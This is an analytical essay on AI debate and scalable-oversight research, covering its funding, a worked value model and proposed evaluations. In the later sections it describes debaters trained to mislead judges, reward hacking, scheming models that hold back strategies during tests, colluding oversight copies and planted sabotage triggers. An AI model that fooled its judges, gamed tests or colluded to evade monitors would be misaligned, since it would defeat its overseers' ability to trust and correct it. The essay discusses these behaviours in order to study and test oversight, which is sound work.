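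*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* is an example of the last kind. It argues that learning should be central to any investigation of scalable oversight, and proves its results for simplified learners that no company would sell as products. Prover-estimator debate has similar open problems, such as how to shrink the enormous estimator in the proof.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) observes that the field has concentrated on machine-learning solutions and has not considered how to combine human and AI raters. Researchers could ask, for instance, whether a model learns better when training gives more weight to verdicts that human judges are confident about. The paper also notes that nobody had tested iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling on realistic tasks, years after these methods were published.

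OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It says it is well placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but that in many useful kinds of inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. OpenAI had a reason to praise these outsiders, since it was announcing a donation to them, but proving a theorem about debate does depend more on mathematical skill than on compute.

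Companies could come to fund more of this work on their own. Once a company depends on AI systems for its own research, persuasive but wrong papers will cost it money, and it will pay for tests that detect obfuscated arguments. But that might happen only after the company has relied on such papers to build something dangerous.

Research without commercial value is also harder to put into practice. Irving's organisation, Resolution, says that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies do frontier deep learning. Even if nobody else would have written a proof, it doesn't reduce the risk unless a developer changes its training because of it.

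### Whether scalable oversight is mostly capabilities research

*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* argues that the field may be harmful, not just redundant. Its author wants developers to restrict AI systems to simpler tasks that people feel able to judge competently with conventional tools, and wants broad agreement against anything more ambitious, such as an AI chief executive. On this view, methods for supervising work that people can't evaluate have little use and mainly help companies build systems they shouldn't build.

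The usual defence is that someone else will do the research anyway. The author is very cautious about this argument because it can suddenly stop being true. When a field is close to agreeing on a norm, a few researchers may decide the outcome by refusing to do the work or carrying on with it. The author would still support scalable oversight for tasks that people can already judge. A developer could ask both unaided people and people with AI help whether a system is safe, and release it only if both groups say yes.

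One commenter replied that the author had chosen the wrong thing to restrict, because the danger comes from a system with the competence of a chief executive, whether or not anyone gives it that job. If companies keep building larger models but train them only on tasks scored by real-world outcomes, the models will get better at predicting and manipulating whatever the score depends on. The commenter would rather stop companies from making such capable models, and thought that opposing alignment work on complex tasks would do harm.

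The author answered that people don't have to choose between the two restrictions, since a society worried and coordinated enough to achieve one could probably achieve the other. The author also thought that without reinforcement learning or similar methods, developers might not get agents for a long time. Another commenter pointed out that a simple program could turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by asking it for the best action, taking that action and asking again. Even if one developer refrains, somebody else will write the program. Companies have since built agents as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face, so the hope of avoiding agents has failed.

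A further reply was that making AI systems do simple things safely also looks like capabilities research, because the author had said it would require models to learn from fewer examples, which would help anyone training a model. Some safety research doesn't overlap with capabilities research at all, but mostly because it has little to do with machine learning.

The DeepMind result is an example of this overlap, because debate made the trained model both less prone to fool its judge and better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why its best score was higher, but they suspect that because the judge stayed reliable, the model kept learning mathematics for longer before it turned to persuasion. If they are right, debate improved the model's capability by making it safer.

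But the two criticisms weaken each other when applied to the same research. If companies would have developed a grading method three months later anyway, publishing it now brings both its benefit and its harm forward by three months. Research that companies would never have done can do more good and more harm. Proofs and tests for obfuscation do best on both questions, because they are unlikely to happen otherwise and don't do much to make a model more useful.

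The post's author later added that the main worry was circularity. People conclude that a system is safe because a safe assistant helped them check it, but nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant. This objection applies even if the research has no effect on capabilities. Debate partly answers it, because its rules don't assume an honest assistant, but many of the premises in the safety case sketch still lack support.

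### Whether partial safety makes developers bolder

Safety measures can backfire if people respond by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Collman thinks AI is unusually prone to this. Research on debate fixes problems that researchers understand well enough to describe, but not the ones they haven't noticed, so perceived risk may fall much more than actual risk. Overestimating other dangers doesn't make up for this, because precautions against one danger don't necessarily protect against another.

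Shah asked why the same argument would not apply to seat belts, since people working on safety in most fields didn't think much about risk compensation and still reduced the danger. Collman agreed about other fields but gave three reasons for treating AI differently. A company can build an AI system without understanding it, whereas most institutions assume that whoever can build a machine knows how it might fail. A single failure could be permanent, so nobody could correct the estimate afterwards. And each generation of AI systems can do new kinds of things, so experience with the last one is a poor guide. He was also thinking less about drivers than about car designers and regulators, who might make different decisions once seat belts exist.

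His list of risky responses includes trusting AI systems in unfamiliar situations, relying on alignment research done by AI and not pushing for international coordination. He also worries that officials who see safety teams at several companies working on debate may conclude that experts consider it good enough, when the researchers only consider it the best they can get. He thinks researchers who hold that view should say so loudly.

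Shah replied that much of this was a separate problem of opportunity cost. A weak measure may reduce the will to adopt a stronger one, and how much that matters depends on how willing people are to make sacrifices for safety, how much time is left and whether the stronger measure is feasible. He was fairly optimistic about people's willingness and the time left, but pessimistic about feasibility. He accepted that risk compensation could in principle make safety work harmful, but thought the effect was too small to change what researchers should work on. Collman wanted him to also consider how much safety each measure would provide.

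Suppose a system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if a company released it and no chance if the company held it back. If the company is 50% likely to release it, the total risk is 5%. Now suppose debate reduces the risk from a release to 8%.

| Chance of release before debate | Chance of release after debate | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 4% |
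| 50% | 62.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 100% | 5% | 8% |
| 95% | 100% | 9.5% | 8% |

If the company is undecided, a moderate rise in confidence cancels the whole benefit. If it was almost certain to release the system anyway, bolder behaviour can't do much damage, because there was little caution to lose. Shah expects the race to continue at much the same speed whatever safety researchers do, which is closer to the last row. Collman thinks humanity will probably not survive if the most reckless companies are left unconstrained, so he concentrates on futures in which governments have constrained them. In those futures, intelligent, well-informed people who are slightly too confident make the decisions, so the first three rows are more relevant.

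Some evidence suggests that progress calms people who work in the field. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Both men may be right, and they were reassured largely by other developments, such as models absorbing human values from text. These cases support the first step of Collman's argument, that perceived risk can fall quickly, but neither is an example of a developer taking a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

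The worry that good results, such as a benchmark score that rises with debate, may reassure managers applies least to research that reports failures. For example, a demonstration that judges can't detect obfuscated arguments gives a manager a reason to wait.

### Who pays for the non-commercial work

Governments, charities and AI companies all fund this work. The largest public programme is the Alignment Project, a fund run by UK AISI that began in July 2025 with over £15 million. By 20 February 2026 it had more than £27 million for about 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

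The funding comes to about £450,000 per project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the final stage. OpenAI said its grant would let the fund support more of the projects that had already been vetted, which suggests that money was one of the limits at that point.

Only part of this funding goes to research on debate. UK AISI says that many of the alignment questions on the fund's agenda concern scalable oversight and debate, partly because its own staff had worked on them. The three projects it highlighted are about an AI system designed to have as little agency as possible, the economics of incentives, and training algorithms whose results are easier to predict. The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. UK AISI later said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications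 were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though other academic grants would follow.

In July 2026, Resolution announced a grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Resolution says the grant has a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for compute. The base alone is about three times the size of the whole Alignment Project, at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026).

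### Resolution's case for theory and automation

Resolution's founders doubt that the companies' experiments will give anyone good reason for confidence before a superintelligence exists. They want reasons to expect that a model will behave as well in the world as it does in tests. They plan to study several approaches, including debate, the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and methods for estimating the probability of very rare behaviour.

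The founders expect these approaches to fill gaps in one another. Learning theory might show whether training reaches the honest strategy from the theorems about debate, and at what stages developers can influence training most. Developers could then use debate to judge which direction to push. The founders want all this work in one organisation because separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would have few chances to do so if superintelligence is only a few years away.

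The other half of the plan is to have AI systems do much of the work. Coding agents have been good enough to run experiments since late 2025, and AI systems have begun to settle open questions in mathematics. Resolution argues that theory makes automation safer because it provides a second way to reject bad ideas. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and experiments let through all the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. Researchers are left with 10 good ideas and 99 bad ones. A mathematical check that independently lets through 10% of bad ideas would reduce the 99 to about 10.

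Experiments and proofs may not be independent checks. Both can rest on the same false assumption, such as that debaters have no hidden goal, and then both miss the same bad ideas. Somebody also has to choose which theorems are worth proving, and Resolution says that AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. It plans to use experienced people for this, and is not confident that automation will work in time, even with AI systems that aren't scheming.

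Resolution would like companies to move their training closer to methods with proven guarantees, even where the theorems' assumptions don't strictly hold. This may be the best anyone can do, but Collman's worry is most serious here, because a company could advertise the theorem and forget the assumptions. Part of Resolution's answer is to remain independent, so that if it finds only obstacles, it can say so more loudly than it could from inside a company. It also believes that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that joining one would push its own staff toward the same approaches.

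### What the money does to the value of one more researcher

When a field is short of money, a donor can make a large difference, and a willing researcher may not find a job. The new grants have changed this for scalable oversight. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers to found new teams now limits how fast funders can spend, and admits that its own recruitment may make the shortage worse. It aims for 40 to 80 staff within two years and was approaching 30 by the time of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

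Some of those people were already doing related work. Resolution merged with Timaeus, an existing non-profit, and took on researchers from UK AISI's alignment team, including Irving. In their case, the grant adds only what they couldn't have achieved before they worked together and had more compute.

How much a new recruit adds depends largely on who would otherwise have taken the job. Choosing one of several equally good applicants over another changes little. If the job would have stayed empty, the recruit adds all of their work, minus whatever they would have done elsewhere. The shortage suggests that jobs for experienced people who can lead a team would often have stayed empty otherwise. More money for compute also increases what such a person can do, since they can direct many AI agents at once.

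The outlook for beginners is less clear. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it takes experienced researchers away from places that might have provided that mentoring. Resolution says new ideas become more valuable once AI systems can test them easily, so a beginner with an original approach could contribute a lot, but may struggle to find anyone to work with.

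Donors can also expect more competition. FAR.AI, another non-profit, obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Resolution expects much more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who became rich through Anthropic's public offering, which Zvi reported in *AI #195* (November 2026). Another $100,000 would hardly change what Resolution can do. It would probably achieve more by paying for a university study of human judges or for a senior researcher's time to train newcomers.

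## Estimate the value and list the evidence that would change it

Research on debate prevents a catastrophe only if several uncertain judgements all turn out right, so people who agree on most of the evidence can still disagree widely about what the research is worth. Writing each judgement as a number shows where they differ. For any one route from research to lower risk, the estimate is

share of total risk removed = R × W × A × N − H.

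R is the share of existential risk from AI that the route could remove if everything went well. W is the chance that the method works on the systems where people need it. A is the chance that developers adopt it in time if it works. N is the share of the research that would not have happened anyway. H is the harm the research does, in the same units as the benefit.

The inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them.

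| Factor | Sceptic | Defender | Defender's figure ÷ sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: share of total risk on the route | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| W: the method works where needed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| A: developers adopt it in time | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| N: would not have happened anyway | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Share of risk removed, before harm | 0.27% | 9% | 33 |

The sceptic and the defender disagree most about whether the method works (W). If the sceptic accepted the defender's figure for W and changed nothing else, the sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.27% to 1.35%. Their estimates would still differ almost sevenfold because they disagree about the other factors.

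These are shares of the risk, not percentage points. If the total risk is 10%, the defender expects the research to lower it to 9.1% and the sceptic to 9.973%. Both estimates cover the whole field. Suppose one more researcher adds 0.2% to the field's useful output and the benefit grows in proportion. That person would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 18 in a million on the defender's figures and by about 1 in 2 million on the sceptic's.

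If the research adds just 0.3% to the risk, through false confidence or faster AI progress, the sceptic's estimate becomes negative, while the defender's falls only to 8.7%. The harm depends partly on what happens when the method fails. Collman told Shah that even a 5% chance of success would be great if, in the other 95% of cases, people realised the approach wasn't working and changed course. He wants principled reasons to believe a failure would be safe.

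### The factors depend on one another

Multiplying average values can give the wrong answer. Suppose W and A both average 0.5, so their product is 25%. If alignment is easy, both might be 0.9, and if it is hard, both might be 0.1. If those two cases are equally likely, the chance that the method works and developers adopt it is 41%. But if the versions that work are the expensive ones, W might be 0.9 and A 0.1 for an expensive version, and W 0.1 and A 0.9 for a cheap one. The chance of both is then 9%.

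Irving fears something like the second pattern. He told 80,000 Hours that the algorithms that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. Developers might be able to use one that is 2 to 10 times slower during a temporary pause, but would find that hard in a race. He thinks even a little government pressure to coordinate could make the difference. An agreement to slow down would therefore raise A, and probably W too, because researchers would have more time to find faults.

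N can also fall as W rises, because companies are most likely to discover a cheap and effective method themselves. Estimating the factors for a specific version, such as prover-estimator debate at five times the usual training cost, lets someone ask how likely companies are to pay for that version if it works.

### How much a test result should change the estimate

A test is informative to the extent that a method that works is more likely to pass it than one that doesn't. Suppose someone starts with a 0.3 chance that debate works. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a pass:

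0.3 × a ÷ (0.3 × a + 0.7 × b),

where a is the chance of passing if debate works and b is the chance of passing if it doesn't.

| Test | a | b | Chance that debate works after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Hard | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

An easy test might be another set of school mathematics problems, and a hard test might be a determined attempt to fool the judges. Passing the hard test would raise the estimate much more than passing the easy one. Failing the easy test would lower it slightly more than failing the hard one, because a working method should pass an easy test.

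The same evidence can bring the sceptic and the defender closer together. After a pass on the hard test, the sceptic's 0.1 becomes 0.4 and the defender's 0.5 becomes 0.86, so they differ by a factor of about two instead of five. The sceptic's overall estimate rises from 0.27% to 1.1%.

This assumes that they agree on a and b. Someone who expects AI systems to change abruptly as they pass human level may think that a method that will fail on superintelligence would still pass any test on today's models. For that person a and b are almost equal, so a pass barely changes their estimate. Irving shows why this matters by comparing capability with alignment. Suppose each new superhuman model has a 20% chance of being weak because its training went wrong, and a 20% chance of taking over the world for the same reason. The company can fix a weak model and try again, but it can't do that after a takeover,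 and over three generations the chance of at least one takeover would be 49%.

Several passes can also be weaker evidence than they appear. Three passes on independent easy tests would raise the figure from 0.3 to 0.77. If all three tests share a flaw that lets bad methods through, the second and third add nothing, and the figure stays at 0.46, its value after one pass. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that people could combine even correct research into overconfident safety assessments. It expects mistakes by AI systems doing research to be more correlated than those of human researchers, because the models share weights, data and training processes. According to the forum post *automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing oversight protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence, so debate may not solve this problem.

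Repeated tuning also weakens a test. Collman criticised the idea that alignment researchers should mostly adjust a method and test it again, because the test then stops being an independent check. Suppose researchers try 20 worthless versions of debate on the hard test, each with an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 88%. Reporting only that a version passed should then raise the estimate from 0.3 to just 0.33. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a final test they never use for tuning and reporting how many versions they tried.

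### Debaters trained to mislead

Most experiments reward a model for satisfying the judge and then measure how good its work is. A red team, a group that tries to break a system, would instead find out how bad the work can become while the judge still approves. The team needs a task on which experts or an expensive check can establish the true quality, and it hides that information from the judge. It then trains the model with the reward

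α × judge's score − (1 − α) × true quality.

With α = 1 this is ordinary training. Lower values of α increasingly reward bad work that looks good. Suppose ordinary training produces a model whose work the judge scores at 0.90 and experts at 0.80, while the red team finds a model whose work scores 0.89 with the judge and 0.30 with experts. At α = 0.8, the first model gets a reward of 0.56 and the second 0.65, so training favours the misleading one. The judge can hardly tell them apart, which should lower W sharply. W should rise if the red team tries hard but can't make the work worse without getting much lower scores from the judge.

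*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a small version of this test. It simulated overseers with various flaws in an environment based on the word game Codenames, and trained models with adversarial incentives of different strengths. Scalable oversight techniques could fully compensate for particular flaws, though they needed more compute. But the researchers chose those flaws, and a real judge may have others that nobody has thought of.

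When there is no answer key, the red team can train two models to contradict each other and still win the judge's approval. If both succeed, the judge has approved at least one wrong answer. Even if they fail, the judge may still be pushing every model towards the same mistake.

Supporters of red-team tests want companies to run them on the model they are about to deploy, in the setting where they will deploy it. Nobody would then have to extrapolate from weaker systems, which partly addresses the worry about abrupt change. But if copies of the model help with the oversight, the red team has to train all of them together to test for collusion. The formal procedures researchers have tried for this all have counterexamples, though fairly unrealistic ones. A scheming model might also avoid using its most effective strategies during the test.

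Researchers can study such a model by building one. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, suggests training a model to misbehave only after a certain number of steps or amount of reward. Kenton and colleagues gave their debaters misleading instructions but left misbehaviour learned in training to future work. Showing that debate training can remove a deeply learned habit of sabotage would be much stronger evidence than showing that it can override a prompt. If the training instead taught the model to hide the habit better, the estimate should fall.

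UK AISI also wants a red-team test for models that give correct answers but choose among them to cause harm. For example, a coding agent might always pick the correct solution that leaves the most openings for a later attack, and an ordinary accuracy score would not detect this.

### Planted obfuscated arguments

UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks researchers to create a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could win with an obfuscated argument. They could take long derivations in physics, the subject of Barnes's debates, and alter one step in each. They would check that the debaters can't find the altered step, then mix these derivations with sound ones of the same length.

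The set must include sound derivations, because a judge who rejects 95% of the altered arguments has achieved little if they also reject 90% of the sound ones. It should also include both delicate and sturdy arguments. Theory already predicts trouble with the delicate ones. If a newer protocol, such as prover-estimator debate, accepted most of the sound sturdy arguments and rejected most of the false ones, W should rise. Failure on the sturdy ones would be bad news, because the theorems predict success there.

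UK AISI suggests trying a newer protocol on existing language models with difficult science questions, such as those in GPQA. But success in short debates would leave the main problem untested, and longer debates may need human debaters, who cost more.

Researchers could also measure how sensitive real arguments are to errors. UK AISI proposes studying how small changes affect oversight protocols. One experiment would change 1% of the answers to subclaims and count how often the final verdict changes. If it changes in 4% of debates, the argument's sensitivity is at least 4, and a carefully chosen set of errors might show that it is higher. Testing arguments from alignment research this way would show whether the theorems apply to the questions that matter most. Low sensitivity would raise the estimate, and sensitivities in the hundreds would lower it, even if debate works well on other subjects.

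### Strong training before anyone knows the answers

Kenton and colleagues say their most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to subjects without verifiable answers. Developers could test this on questions whose answers arrive later. Debaters could argue about whether a published result will replicate, how an unfinished experiment will turn out, or what will happen in a political dispute over the next two months. Developers would train on the judge's verdicts alone for a number of steps fixed in advance, record the final model's answers, and check them once the outcomes are known.

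Past events would give quicker results, but the model may already have read about them. The debate-trained model should be compared with the same starting model trained for equally long by the judge without a critic. If the debate-trained model ends up more accurate, and more training doesn't make it worse, both W and A should rise, because developers could use the method on work they can't mark. If the judge's approval keeps rising while accuracy falls, the success in mathematics probably won't carry over.

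If the two models answer separate sets of questions, such a test would need about 1,500 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% accuracy.

The choice of questions also matters, since on most tasks a score may rise simply because the debaters are newer models, which isn't evidence about oversight. UK AISI therefore wants realistic tasks on which larger models do no better than smaller ones. It also proposes a benchmark for research advice whose scores don't just follow general progress in AI.

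Experimenters should score the reasoning as well as the final answer. In the mathematics experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Because flawed reasoning can lead to a correct result, a judge that found a flaw might still have had to work out the answer itself. Debate is supposed to spare the judge this work, so a test that scores the argument would be closer to the theory.

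The same experiment includes a useful check on whether training has settled. The win rate can stay steady while both debaters are still improving, so Kenton and colleagues matched saved versions of Alice and Bob against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through, and Bob after about 25%. This check can detect debaters that are still changing, but it can't show that they have found the best strategy.

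### Expert human judges

UK AISI recommends starting with small trial experiments to work out how to design studies with human judges. A larger study could recruit specialists to judge claims from unpublished papers, some of which contain errors that the authors found later. One group would watch debates, and another would have the same time and search tools but no debaters. At least some of the debates should be long enough to contain an obfuscated argument.

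Researchers need to know both the judges' average score and whether the judges err on the same questions. Suppose nine judges are each wrong about 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2% of the time, but if they all err on the same questions, it is still wrong 20% of the time. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk.

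A good study would therefore recruit judges with different training and beliefs, record which questions they get wrong, and then pay debaters to look for those questions. W should rise if specialists judge better with debate than with the same amount of time alone, and if debaters can't find mistakes that most judges share. If debaters soon learn which subjects nearly all judges get wrong, adding more judges won't help much.

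Michael raises a problem that even perfect judges of fact would not solve. Developers can agree on rules for judging whether a statement is true, but people want different things, may ask for something other than what they want, and may be mistaken about what they want. He proposes an experiment called specification sandwiching, in which someone writes down what an AI system should do, then revises this with help from another AI system that encourages reflection. The experiment succeeds if that person later considers the new version better. Since a manipulated person might say the same, researchers also need ways to detect manipulation. Failure to solve this problem would lower R more than W, because debate could work well on factual questions and still leave much of the danger in place.

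### A widening capability gap

Researchers could keep the same judge and use stronger models as debaters in each round. Before each new round, they would predict the judge's accuracy using only the earlier rounds. If accuracy goes from 90% to 88% to 86% as predicted, a developer has some reason to trust the next prediction. A sudden fall to 60% would show that the judge's accuracy when debaters are slightly more capable than the judge doesn't reliably predict its accuracy when they are much more capable.

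When Kenton and colleagues gave a weakened judge both a critique and a rebuttal, its verdicts got worse during training at about the same rate as the normal judge's did with only a critique, though it started out less accurate. This is encouraging because, they suggest, the rate may matter more than the starting accuracy for keeping the trained model accurate. Tests should therefore measure both the judge's starting accuracy and how quickly it deteriorates at each gap between judge and model.

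The judge's approval is not enough to measure success, so researchers also need evaluators who are stronger than the training judge and whose verdicts are never used in training. In Irving's example, a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player.

The judges in these experiments still have to be either AIs that resemble the debaters or people who can partly understand the models they face. Kenton and colleagues point out that the gap between a person and a superhuman system may lead to different kinds of failure, but that their set-up may be realistic if each generation of AI systems judges the next. Success across several generations should therefore raise W considerably for someone who expects that arrangement, and less for someone who expects people to judge superintelligence directly.

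### Proofs that tolerate systematic judge error

The forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* formalizes what such a proof would have to show, namely that M(H) is safe. H is a human judge who, given a question, returns each possible answer with some probability. M is the rest of the oversight procedure, including its use of counterarguments, its rules for consulting the judge and the judges' training. The difficult case is a judge who gives the same wrong answer every time.

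Suppose M accepts a claim only after three separate arguments for it succeed, and an argument for a false claim succeeds only if it ends on a question that judges get wrong. If judges are wrong about 1% of final questions and chance alone decides where each argument ends, M accepts one false claim in a million. If a dishonest debater can steer all three arguments to questions that judges get wrong, the extra arguments give no protection. A proof therefore needs an assumption about how easily debaters can find the judges' mistakes, which a study of expert judges could test. If the assumption held up, the proof and the study together would raise W more than either would alone.

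A negative theorem could be just as important. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for impossibility results as well as guarantees. If someone proved that every practical protocol fails once a debater can find the judge's mistakes, W would fall for superhuman debaters even if every experiment so far had gone well. Irving told 80,000 Hours that complexity theorists already celebrate results of this kind, such as the three known barriers to settling whether P equals NP. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles as it finds them and to value them as highly as successes.

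### Documented use in frontier training

Evidence about A has to come mainly from companies. A useful report would state which parts of a released model's training used debate, how much compute this took compared with an ordinary AI judge, and how well the judge did on checks not used in training, and independent evaluators should be able to confirm it. The strongest favourable evidence would be a company that kept using debate when it cost several times as much, or delayed a release because the model failed a debate-based test. A company that tried the full method and went back to a single critique to save money would support the sceptic.

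Adoption doesn't always make outside research more valuable. Suppose a company announces that it trained its latest model with a form of debate it developed itself. The sceptic might raise A from 0.3 to 0.6 but lower N from 0.3 to 0.15, because the company evidently didn't need outside help. The estimate would stay at 0.27%. If the company had instead used an outside group's protocol that it wouldn't have found in time on its own, N would stay at 0.3 and the estimate would double to 0.54%.
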